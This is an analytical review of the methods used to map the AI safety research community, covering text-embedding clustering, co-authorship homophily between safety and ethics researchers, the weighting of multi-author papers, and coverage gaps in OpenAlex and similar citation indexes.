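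The team compared the texts by their wording. A language model called SPECTER turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, and similar texts got similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead. SPECTER's developers trained it using citations between papers, so citation habits may have affected which texts got similar numbers.

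The team then divided the texts with k-means, which requires the user to choose the number of clusters, k. The method starts with k points as centres and assigns each text to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. If k is five, it returns five clusters, whether or not the texts form natural groups.

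Suppose six papers lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a line. With k set to 2, the best division is 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, with centres at 2 and 5. The sum of the squared distances between the papers and their centres is

1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4.

The best possible sum is 17.5 with one cluster, 1.5 with three, and 0 with six. More clusters always allow a closer fit, so analysts often plot the sum against k and look for the value of k after which it stops falling steeply. Here that value is 2, even though the papers are evenly spaced, with no gap between 3 and 4.

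Kirchner and colleagues used a plot of this kind to choose five clusters. They call the division "unbiased" but acknowledge that the number of subfields is partly subjective. K-means gave them much the same clusters on every run. This rules out some chance effects of the starting points, but the six evenly spaced papers would also divide the same way nearly every time.

The names of the clusters came from the team. They looked at which researchers had written the most in each cluster, chose a label, and then checked it against the most frequent words:

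| Label | Texts | Most prolific authors, with number of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23), Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13), Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10), Armstrong (9) |
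| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo (25), Shah (25) |

Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment, and tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. Alignment foundations covers attempts to make the basic concepts precise. Value alignment is about learning what people prefer and stopping AI systems from acting against it. The appendix labels some of these clusters differently, using "reinforcement learning" for agent alignment and "language modeling" for tool alignment. Both sets of labels fit, but calling a cluster "language modeling" rather than "tool alignment" makes it sound like a technique instead of a research programme.

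The sizes in the table add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the 2,845 texts the team says it analysed. Either the clustering included other texts or it counted some texts twice.

The clusters partly follow where people published. The texts on foundations, values and governance came mostly from the forum, and those on agents and tools mostly from arXiv. Theorists may have preferred the forum. A method that compares wording could also separate two texts on the same problem because a forum post's opening paragraphs read differently from a paper's abstract.

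Kirchner and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. Its AUC was 0.75, which means that it would score a random alignment paper higher than a random paper from the other set three times out of four. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The true performance may be a little better, because any alignment paper that the team had overlooked would count as one of the others.

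They then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's main AI section and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%, more than six times the number they had chosen by hand. Alignment papers made up 30% of the training data but surely a much smaller share of all AI papers, so even a modest false positive rate could mean that most of the added papers were not about alignment. They redrew the map with the new papers and reported that the five clusters still held together. However, they kept the original cluster labels and did not rerun k-means, so this tested the map more than the clusters.

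### Looking for groups among the authors

SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, so checking how the names are distributed is a rough test of whether Kirchner's clusters are groups of people. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters. Of his 239 texts in those four, 64% are in foundations, 23% in value alignment, 9% in agent alignment and 4% in governance. If each cluster were a separate group, he would be a leading member of four. Crane's model allows for people who connect groups, but a simpler explanation is that Armstrong wrote about several subjects.

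Armstrong was unusually prolific, so he is more likely than most people to appear in several lists. Of the 21 people who fill the table's 25 places, 19 appear only once and Paul Christiano appears twice. Most of these researchers therefore specialised, at least compared with Armstrong. We would expect this if the clusters were groups, but also if they were only topics, because most researchers write mainly about a few subjects.

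The agent alignment cluster looks more like a group. Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell were all professors at the University of California, Berkeley. But we know this from the university and could not have learned it from the wording of their papers. Four professors at one university could be part of an invisible college, but they don't make up one by themselves.

The foundations cluster comes closest to having the small nucleus that Price and Beaver described. Its five most prolific authors have 444 texts between them, at most 45% of the cluster, while the top five in tool alignment have at most 13%. The true shares are lower if any of them wrote together. Two of the top five in foundations, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This makes the cluster a good place to look for an invisible college. However,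 forum posts are quicker to write than papers and usually have one author, so a few enthusiasts could dominate a subject without working together.

The team used the names to choose the labels, so the match between names and topics doesn't independently confirm them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that similar texts need not share a method or a research agenda. An agenda's critics use many of the same words as its supporters, so wording may be an even worse way than citation to tell the two apart.

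Azmi and colleagues' separate map of co-authorship gives a different picture, with Xingyu Zhao and Xiaowei Huang at the centre with nine publications each. The team did not single out Yampolskiy on that map, though he had nearly three times as many publications. Their keyword map, which shows no people, links existential risk with superintelligence and value alignment, and puts ethics and governance in another area. To turn it into a list of possible groups, someone would have to go back to the papers and decide which keyword best represents each author.

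A topic map can still help a newcomer interested in reward learning find what to read, and it can show where research is growing. In the clusters that Toner and Acharya found, the United States led in all three areas, China's output grew quickly in robustness, and the European Union was a close second in interpretability. But a funder with two similar applications would learn from the map only that both applicants work on the same topic, which the applications already show.

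### Maps from 2025 and 2026

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) placed AI in a wider literature on disasters that could kill a large share of humanity. They collected all 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, a free database, that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They linked documents that shared references and clustered them by modularity.

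They also reduced the influence of famous works. A book cited by 100 documents in the collection adds only 1/100 to the strength of the link between any two of them, while a reference cited by only two documents adds 1/2. This is sensible when looking for groups, because two people who both cite *Superintelligence* may have nothing else in common, while two who cite the same obscure report are more likely to have heard about it from each other.

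The nine team members then acted as expert reviewers. Each read the titles and abstracts and described every cluster independently before they agreed on names together. They dropped eight clusters that a majority thought irrelevant, such as any in which "existential risk" referred to a patient's illness, and later three more with very few relevant documents. Having several people judge each cluster improves on the immunology study, but as in that study, they judged what the documents were about.

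AI was one of the ten clusters that remained. AI safety is therefore at most a single topic on this map, alongside climate change and pandemics, so the map can't show any groups within the field. Another cluster covers global resilience and food security. Two members of the team, including its lead author, worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that studies this subject. That one organisation may account for much of the cluster, but a reader would have to check the authors' affiliations to find out.

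The 2026 map by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh covers AI safety in much more detail. After an automated analysis of the papers' wording, they defined 56 narrow categories of risk for safety papers and 60 for ethics papers. One of them then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to up to three categories. This method doesn't force a paper into a single cluster, but the assignments depend on one person's judgement.

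AI safety and AI ethics share many problems, including how to explain what AI systems do, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and misuse. But papers in one field rarely engage with the other in depth, so a shared topic is not good evidence of contact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read 3,536 papers in full and score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. About 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics, and 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety. Only 163 papers, or 4.6%, did more than mention the other field in passing or borrow a little from it.

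The exact numbers are uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model was only moderate, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores when persuaded, so the higher figures are not an independent check. Still, the model would have to be badly wrong for most of these papers to be in serious discussion with the other field.

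A paper that does not engage with a field as a whole may still cite individual researchers from it, and its author may talk to them often. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore limit their conclusions to the problems the two fields share. They leave studying the communities to sociologists and anthropologists, who can visit and interview the researchers.

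## Who writes with whom in AI safety

Two teams have studied researchers through the papers they write together. Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers co-author papers. Two social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped the people who wrote 200 well-known safety papers.

### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main contribution was in neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

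Roytburg and Miller gave three reasons for leaving out arXiv. Preprints have not passed peer review, so they may not show who really takes part in a field. Many are early versions of conference papers, so some work would count twice. And nobody could find all the relevant preprints without following connections from paper to paper, which would distort a study of connections. The third reason is a good one, because a corpus collected by following links will look well connected whatever the field is like. But they acknowledged that their corpus lacks journal articles, company reports and influential preprints.

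Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper. A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that are safety keywords, so a paper that matches "reward hacking", "red teaming" and "algorithmic bias" scores 2/3. A paper that scores 1 is labelled "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Their appendix lists "transparency" as an ethics keyword and "AI transparency" as a safety keyword, so a paper that uses the second phrase probably matches both.

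Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, using the scores of all their papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This removed 78% of the authors, probably including many students and fellows. Of the 4,564 who remained, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

### What the 83.1% counts

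Homophily is the share of links that join two members of the same category. Roytburg and Miller report 83.1% homophily across the whole author network. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2%. They interpret the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, so that interpretation depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated those authors' links.

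The three percentages provide a clue. Suppose there are only two categories, with 100 links between them. For 73.5% of safety researchers' links to stay on their own side, there must be about 277 links within safety. For ethics, the same calculation gives about 214. Overall homophily is then

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 0.831,

which is exactly the published figure. The calculation also reproduces the overall figures that Roytburg and Miller give after removing the best-connected authors, to within rounding. Mixed authors were therefore not a third category in this measure. Either Roytburg and Miller left them out, or they put each one on the safety side or the ethics side.

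Leaving out the mixed authors would have made homophily 100%, because a pure safety author has written only safety papers and a pure ethics author only ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. The study most likely assigned each mixed author to the side closer to their score, which anyone can check because the version published in July 2026 links to the code. If it did, two people who both work on safety and ethics could count as a collaboration within safety, and the 83.1% does not describe exclusive specialists.

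The number of mixed authors also suggests that many people write in both fields. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had written something that matched the other field's keywords. Researchers do specialise, because this share would be higher if papers were assigned at random. About 45% of the papers were pure safety and 46% pure ethics, so if every author had exactly two papers picked at random from the corpus, about 59% of authors would be mixed. The figure would be higher still for authors with more papers.

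Roytburg and Miller compared their result with null models. In one, they shuffled the labels among the authors, which should leave about half of the links within a category. The real figure was far higher. However, this comparison ignores that co-authors share the papers that determine their labels.

To see how much this matters, suppose that someone labels every paper safety or ethics by tossing a coin. Two co-authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and each takes the label that most of their papers have. If the shared paper is labelled safety, each author ends up in safety unless both of their other papers are labelled ethics, so the probability is 3/4. The chance that the two have the same label is

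(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625.

Suppose each paper is randomly given one of two equally likely labels, and each author takes the most common label among their three papers. Two authors who share two of their papers then have a 0.75 chance of getting the same label, and two who share all three always get the same one. A network of close collaborators would therefore show high homophily even with meaningless labels. A stricter null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute each author's label. The real homophily might well exceed that model's level too, but by less.

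The choice of conferences may also have contributed to the separation. AIES and FAccT, the two ethics conferences, supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. If they attract lawyers, sociologists and others who rarely publish at machine learning conferences, some of the separation is between disciplines. Nearly any two subjects would probably show some separation, so it would help to compare this homophily with that of another pair, such as computer vision and robotics.

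### Bridges between the fields

Roytburg and Miller also looked at the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers. They measured how many of these chains passed through the authors with the most links, and then removed some of those authors:

| Chains passing through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
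| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

They conclude that communication between the fields depends on a few people and is extremely fragile. But the top 1% of authors, who carry 58.0% of the chains between safety and ethics researchers, still carry 52.9% when the labels are shuffled so that each group is a random set of people. This is because well-connected authors lie on most of the short routes through this network, whichever people the routes connect. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% are related to safety and ethics.

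The 0.0% is less dramatic than it looks because the top 1% are about 46 people, and removing the 100 authors with the most links should remove all of them. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity fell much faster in the real network than in the null models, but after 200 authors were removed, the share for the top 5% had fallen less in the real network than in either null model. They also attribute the figure of more than 85% to 5% of papers in the abstract, but to 5% of authors in the table.

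The lengths of the chains tell a more complicated story. Roytburg and Miller report the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Only 16.9% of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled. Two ethics researchers are even less likely to be that close, so ethics researchers seem to be scattered as well as some distance from safety researchers. At seven steps, the difference between same-field and mixed pairs was only one percentage point and not statistically significant.

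The comparison with 21.5% may also exaggerate the gap. If the table covers only pure authors, shuffling labels among them would give about 18.6% at five steps, the average over all their pairs. The higher number suggests that the shuffling also gave labels to mixed authors, who have probably written more papers and are easier to reach.

The split may still be real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the text of the papers instead of the author lists, and also found little engagement between the fields. About 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the safety field's way of framing problems outright, while 0.3% of safety papers rejected the ethics field's. Safety papers were more likely to include ethical concerns without discussing the ethics field's positions.

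Safety and ethics research overlapped most directly on value alignment. Of the 59 papers that engaged seriously with both fields and combined their ideas, about 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that did not engage with the other field. None of the 59 dealt with robustness against attacks. A group that spans safety and ethics is probably easiest to find among people who write about whose values an AI system should follow. Critics who reject the other field's framing would be connected to it in a citation network but not in a co-authorship network, which is one reason to use both.

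Roytburg and Miller used their co-authorship network to measure the distance between two categories they had already defined. They did not search the network for clusters. The safety side could have the same homophily whether it contains one invisible college, 20 or none.

### The authors of 200 well-known papers

For *What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post, Anna Thieser and a fellow student collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, aiming to represent what practitioners see as the field's essential reading. They started with landmark papers, followed discussions on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and X, and looked up prominent researchers. Then they compared their list with four existing reading lists, including one from a Berkeley research centre and one from a Harvard course.

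The papers had 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Over 95% of the authors were in a single connected part of the network. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community, but large connected parts are normal in co-authorship networks. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built seven such networks from databases in physics, biomedicine and computer science, and the largest connected part of each contained between 57% and 93% of its authors. The highest figure was for biomedicine, where about 1.4 million people were connected, far too many to be one research group.

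The selection of papers probably raised the figure for AI safety. Famous papers often have famous authors, who tend to appear on several of them. The 200 papers also have 1,815 authors, an average of at least nine per paper, so each paper connects many people. In the much larger conference corpus, only 40% of pairs of safety researchers were within seven steps of each other.

The students found that authors who had listed more than one affiliation were central to connecting the network. They measured this with betweenness, the number of shortest chains between other people that pass through an author. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

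Part of this result comes from how a co-authorship network works. A paper's co-authors are all linked to each other, so someone with only one paper is never needed to connect two of them and has a betweenness of exactly zero. An author also usually needs at least two papers to show a change of affiliation. Both measures therefore pick out people with several papers.

Judging by the students' numbers, most authors probably scored zero. If a quarter of the 1,815 authors, about 454, were above the 75th percentile, then 60% of them, or 272, would have had several affiliations. But at most 181 authors did, so fewer than about 300 can have been above the 75th percentile, which is possible if everyone else is tied. A fairer test would compare movers with non-movers who have written the same number of papers.

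### A trading zone?

The students also built a network of institutions, linking two when their researchers wrote a paper together. They gave more weight to papers with several authors from each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central in the network. The students concluded that the companies were "surprisingly insular".

They measured centrality by an institution's links to other central institutions. A paper written entirely within a company adds to its output but not to its links, so a company can rank first for papers and much lower for centrality. Such a company could reasonably be called insular, but it doesn't necessarily have few outside collaborators. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that Google DeepMind staff appeared on more papers led by other organisations than on papers led by Google DeepMind.

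The students also report an assortativity of 0.087. Assortativity measures how much more often links join nodes of the same kind than chance would predict. It is 0 when there is no preference and 1 when every link joins two of the same kind. The kinds here seem to be universities, companies and non-profits. If chance alone would put half of the links between institutions of the same kind, an assortativity of 0.087 means that

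0.5 + 0.087 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.54

of them are. So institutions seem to show only a slight preference for their own kind.

However, the network of institutions treats each one as a single node, which leaves out collaboration inside it, including hundreds of links between colleagues at OpenAI. There are also far fewer AI companies than universities, so a company's outside links will mostly be with universities unless it avoids them. In the network of individual authors, academics and company researchers did form separate clusters.

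The students describe AI safety as a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for places where physicists with different aims and methods worked together. In their version, universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but remain independent. The idea fits a field in which separate clusters have many links between them, but shared papers are evidence only of the exchange of knowledge. Acknowledgements would be better evidence of exchanges of money and computing power, and legitimacy would be hard to measure.

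Career moves could also explain a bridge between two groups. A researcher might write papers with colleagues at Berkeley, then take a job at Anthropic and write papers with colleagues there. The network would show a bridge between Berkeley and Anthropic, although the researcher's move may be the only connection between them. The researcher may still talk to their old colleagues every week or may have lost touch with them.

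### Fellows with two addresses

One commenter on the students' post thought that 200 papers were too few. MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and the commenter estimated that papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another commenter pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so far more people use the famous papers than wrote them. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they worried that this would give a distorted picture of such a fragmented field.

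The first commenter also suggested that fellowship programmes might explain why universities looked so central. Thieser and her colleague agreed that the result might be an artifact, since fellows may list their home university as their affiliation. They planned to check how many authors in their data were mentors or fellows.

For example, suppose that two MATS fellows, one enrolled at Oxford and one at ETH Zurich, write a paper with a mentor at Google DeepMind. Their addresses link Oxford with ETH, Oxford with DeepMind, and ETH with DeepMind. All three links involve a university, even though the universities may have had no part in the project. If both fellows are counted under MATS instead, the only link is between MATS and DeepMind.

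Neither version is wrong. Oxford may have trained one of the fellows and may employ them again in the autumn. But someone looking for research groups would want to know about MATS, because the two fellows probably met there. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* therefore counts a fellowship programme as the host even when only the acknowledgements mention it. This helped MATS rank first when each paper counted only for its lead organisation.

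That method's classifier deliberately used a looser rule for crediting papers to non-commercial organisations than to companies, so it credited Mila with some papers that Mila researchers had only co-written or supervised. Mila's second place in the ranking may depend partly on this rule.

### Papers with very long author lists

The students' results also depend on how they handled papers with many authors. A paper with three authors creates three links, and a paper with 100 authors creates

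100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950.

If every link counts equally, the long paper has 1,650 times as much influence on the network as the short one. The students reduced this gap by giving each link from a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1), which they call "Newman's weighting".

Newman actually proposed 1/(n − 1) in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, and Pepe used the same weight for his sensor-network researchers. Newman's reasoning was that a scientist with n − 1 co-authors divides their time equally among them, so they know each one 1/(n − 1) times as well as they would know a sole co-author. The weights from separate papers are added together. For example, two people who wrote three papers together, with four, two and three authors, have a link of

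1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6.

The square root makes a big difference on long papers:

| Weight of each link | Total for 3 authors | Total for 100 authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,950 | 1,650 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 2.12 | 497.5 | 235 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 1.5 | 50 | 33 |

With Newman's weight, each author's links from a paper add up to 1, however many co-authors there are. A 100-author paper therefore has about 33 times the total weight of a three-author paper, because it has about 33 times as many authors. With the square root, the links of each of the 100 authors add up to nearly 10. The square root may only be a mistake in the students' description, but if they used it in their calculations, papers with many authors had much more influence than Newman intended.

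Weighting the links between co-authors can change who looks important. In Newman's physics data, the people with the shortest average distance to everyone else were always experimentalists, because they work in large teams. Once he weighted the links, experimentalists no longer dominated the list. One theorist with only three co-authors came fifth out of about 8,000, because those three were very well connected and had written many papers with him.

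Consensus reports are an extreme case because they have so many authors. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 has 96, according to the reference list in Roytburg and Miller's paper, so it would link 4,560 pairs of people in a co-authorship network. The 96 include Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity, and Deborah Raji, who is known for her work on holding AI companies to account. All three would look like collaborators. Roytburg and Miller's own network avoids this problem because it contains only conference papers.

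To see what such a report can do to clusters, suppose that its 96 authors came from 12 separate groups of eight, and that each group had written one paper together. Before the report, the network has 12 unconnected parts, and any algorithm will find them. Afterwards, everyone has a link to everyone else. The modularity of the correct division, which scores 0 if everyone is in one cluster, then depends on the weights:

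| Weight of each link | Share of total weight inside the 12 groups | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for any pair that has written together | 7% | −0.010 |
| 1/√(n − 1) | 27% | 0.188 |
| 1/(n − 1) | 54% | 0.454 |

Without weights, the groups disappear, and putting all 96 people in one cluster scores higher than dividing them correctly. With Newman's weight, the groups stay clearly visible. But no weight can split the network into separate parts, because one link between each group and the next, however weak, is enough to connect them all. The students' figure of over 95% would therefore be the same whichever weight was used.

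The simplest remedy is to leave out papers with more than, say, 20 authors and see whether the results change. This would remove consensus reports, but also company papers whose 40 authors see each other daily. A careful map would show the network both with and without these papers.

### What a shared paper is evidence of

Newman thought it "probably fair to say" that most co-authors know each other, apart from those in very large collaborations. The best test of this assumption is Pepe's survey, which found that at least 64% of co-author pairs had met. But few of the papers in his study had more than six authors, and none had more than 14, so the share would probably be lower in the students' corpus.

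For papers with few authors, co-authorship is fairly good evidence for two of the five criteria for an invisible college. The authors have worked on a shared problem, and they probably know of each other. They must also have communicated to write the paper, though perhaps only through a few comments on a shared document. Two people who exchange drafts for years without writing together have more of the informal contact that defines a college, but a co-authorship network does not link them.

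Affiliations can show whether a cluster covers several institutions, subject to the problem of fellows' addresses. However, co-authorship clusters may tend to follow institutions. Rodriguez and Pepe (2008), in *On the relationship between the structural and socioacademic communities*, ran four clustering algorithms on 291 researchers from the sensor-network centre that Pepe later surveyed. All four produced clusters that were related to the researchers' departments and institutions. Only one produced clusters related to academic rank, and none produced clusters related to country of origin.

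This result was disappointing for the centre's organisers, because the centre existed to bring several universities and disciplines together. In one cluster that Rodriguez and Pepe examined closely, nearly everyone was a computer scientist, and all but three were at the University of California, Los Angeles. If co-authorship clusters in AI safety also follow employers, an algorithm will mostly find laboratories and company teams. An invisible college would then appear as a few links between clusters, which are easy to mistake for noise.

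Influence is the hardest criterion to judge from author lists. A central author may be someone whose opinion everyone respects, a mentor who supervises six fellows a year and is listed as an author on each paper, or an engineer who runs experiments for many teams. Peer ratings like those Zaltman collected could distinguish these people, but betweenness can't.

Co-authorship links also stay in a network unless whoever builds it removes them. The students' network covers 11 years, so two people who wrote one paper in 2015 and never worked together again are still connected in it. Newman used only five years of papers, partly because people enter and leave a field and its collaborations change. In AI safety, where most of the conference papers are from the past two years, even five years may be too long.

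## Forum posts, company pages and preprints that the indexes miss

A network can only show the papers and people in its data, however carefully someone weights the links. For a large literature, the data usually come from an index such as Scopus or OpenAlex, which is a database of publications and their references. These indexes cover forums and company websites poorly, and the resulting gaps and errors can hide a group, split one in two or merge two into one.

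### One work in six pieces

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is about the danger of training producing a model with its own goals. It appeared both as an arXiv preprint and as a sequence of five posts on the Alignment Forum. OpenAlex takes most of its records from registries of scholarly works and repositories such as arXiv, so it should have a record for the preprint but probably has none for the posts.

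Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, explain what happens when a paper cites something without a record. OpenAlex drops the reference. Scopus and its competitor Web of Science keep it as a secondary entry, which doesn't appear in searches but still counts as a citation. Under OpenAlex's rule, we would expect these links to survive:

| Link | In OpenAlex? |
|---|---|
| Between the five authors | Yes, if the preprint has a record |
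| From a paper that cites the preprint | Yes, if the software matches the reference correctly |
| From a paper that cites one of the posts | No |
| From a forum post that links to either version | No |
| From someone who commented on a post to its authors | No |

In their study of alignment research, Kirchner and colleagues cite both Hubinger's preprint and *What failure looks like*, an Alignment Forum post by Paul Christiano. OpenAlex would probably keep the first reference and lose the second, so the co-citation link between the two would disappear.

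Of the 54 entries in their reference list, 10 are posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and another 13 are websites, wikis or code. If an index has no record of any of these 23, only 31 references remain. The number of co-cited pairs then falls from 54 × 53 / 2 = 1,431 to 31 × 30 / 2 = 465, so losing 43% of the references removes 68% of the links. A paper about forum research probably cites forums more than most papers do. There seems to be no published count of how often AI safety papers cite forum posts or company research pages.

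Because the indexes miss forum posts, clustering could fail to find a group that writes mainly on the forum, as many theorists do. If a group publishes its ideas as posts and its experiments as papers, the index would contain only the experiments, and people who wrote only posts would seem to have contributed nothing.

Company websites cause the same problem. Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish long articles on the Transformer Circuits site. One of these, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), also has an arXiv version, but a well-known sequel, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), came out only on the site. An index built from repositories would include the first and probably miss the second. A newcomer who relied on it might think the team had dropped the subject.

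Google Scholar covers more of the web, but unevenly. The EA Forum post *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts* reports that some of the forum's posts have appeared in its results. On LessWrong, *citability of lesswrong and the alignment forum* says there is no easy way to cite either site in academic papers. In a comment, the owner of gwern.net describes adding hidden tags that help Google Scholar recognise the site's pages. Google Scholar still sometimes treats citations to one page as citations to several works, which the owner merges by hand, and few forum authors are likely to do all this.

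### Links outside the reference list

Forum authors mostly cite each other's work with hyperlinks in the text, but indexing software usually looks for a reference list at the end of a paper. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes the process used by Semantic Scholar, a free index run by the Allen Institute for AI. Its software extracts the text from a paper's PDF, finds the reference list and divides each entry into parts such as title and authors. It then searches the index for a record with a similar title and authors.

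A link can fail at any of these steps. A forum post usually has no PDF, and a hyperlink in the middle of a paper isn't in its reference list. *S2ORC* (2019), which describes an earlier collection built from Semantic Scholar, reports that the software needed a title to link a reference, so it could not use a bare web address.

The software may also misread the author. Kirchner and colleagues mention that alignment researchers exchange ideas by instant messaging, and cite the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of published discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, Christiano and others. These discussions are unusually good evidence of direct contact, but the reference list gives their author as "Institute, M. I. R.", because software treated the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a person with the surname Institute. A program that used this entry would add a researcher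 who does not exist and omit the people who took part.

### How complete the indexes are

OpenAlex links the references of ordinary journal papers about as well as its commercial competitors, Web of Science and Scopus. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) compared 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that all three databases contained. OpenAlex linked each publication to an average of 34.9 other works in its database, and the other two averaged 33.4 each. The full reference lists averaged about 43 entries, so roughly a fifth of the references were missing from OpenAlex.

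These publications were probably among the best documented, because each had the same permanent identifier, or DOI, in all three databases. Across OpenAlex as a whole, Borrego and Urbano found that 64% of records showed no references. Some of these records must be for documents that never had any, but others have lost them. For one article they examined, OpenAlex listed five of the nine references. One of the four missing references was to a book that OpenAlex had a record of.

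*Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) found the same problem in a small manual check of 30 publications. Papers with incomplete reference lists lacked 57% of their references on average. Only 11% of the missing references were to websites, while 39% were to works already in OpenAlex. Adding forum posts to an index would therefore not restore all its missing citation links, because the index also fails to match some references to works it already contains.

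*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* (Zhou, Liang and Acuna, 2026) found that OpenAlex was more likely to lack references for articles from less prestigious journals and institutions. If the same applies in AI safety, a small non-profit's papers will be missing more citation links than a famous university's, and the non-profit's researchers will look more isolated than they are.

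Even for arXiv, estimates of OpenAlex's coverage vary widely. In a message to OpenAlex users, Miura (2025) reported that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing, mostly from 2007 to 2021, along with 74% of its astrophysics papers. But in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, Miura and Sakata (2026) searched OpenAlex for 2.6 million arXiv preprints and found 97.4% of them. They used a snapshot that covered papers up to about the end of 2024, while Miura sent the message in November 2025, the month OpenAlex released a rewritten version called Walden. The rewrite may have removed records, or Miura may have matched papers differently in the two analyses.

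If 24% is right, the damage to a citation network is greater than it sounds, because a link needs records for both papers. When papers go missing at random, the share of links that survives is

0.76 × 0.76 = 0.58.

A team whose ten papers all cite each other would keep about 26 of its 45 links. Hubinger's preprint is from 2019, in the period with most of the missing records. Anyone mapping alignment research should therefore check that well-known papers like this one are in the data before running a clustering algorithm.

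Conference papers are also harder to count after the rewrite. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared records for works published from 2018 to 2024 before and after the rewrite. The number that OpenAlex assigned to conferences fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, while the number assigned to repositories rose more than sixfold. Haupka compared totals, not individual records, so the conference papers may have disappeared or only changed category. Either way, a researcher who selected papers by conference would get a different corpus. The rewrite also improved some things, including the number of references for most large publishers.

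### Two versions of one paper

A machine learning paper often appears on arXiv and later at a conference. Some authors then cite the preprint and others the conference version. According to Miura, OpenAlex counts citations to a preprint and to its journal version separately. Separate counts help people who study preprints, but they weaken the links in a citation map.

Suppose 20 papers cite both of a group's two main results, and each result has two versions. If their authors choose at random which version to cite, the single co-citation link of strength 20 becomes four links with an average strength of 5. An analyst who ignores links weaker than 10 will probably lose the connection between the two results, and the clustering may split the group.

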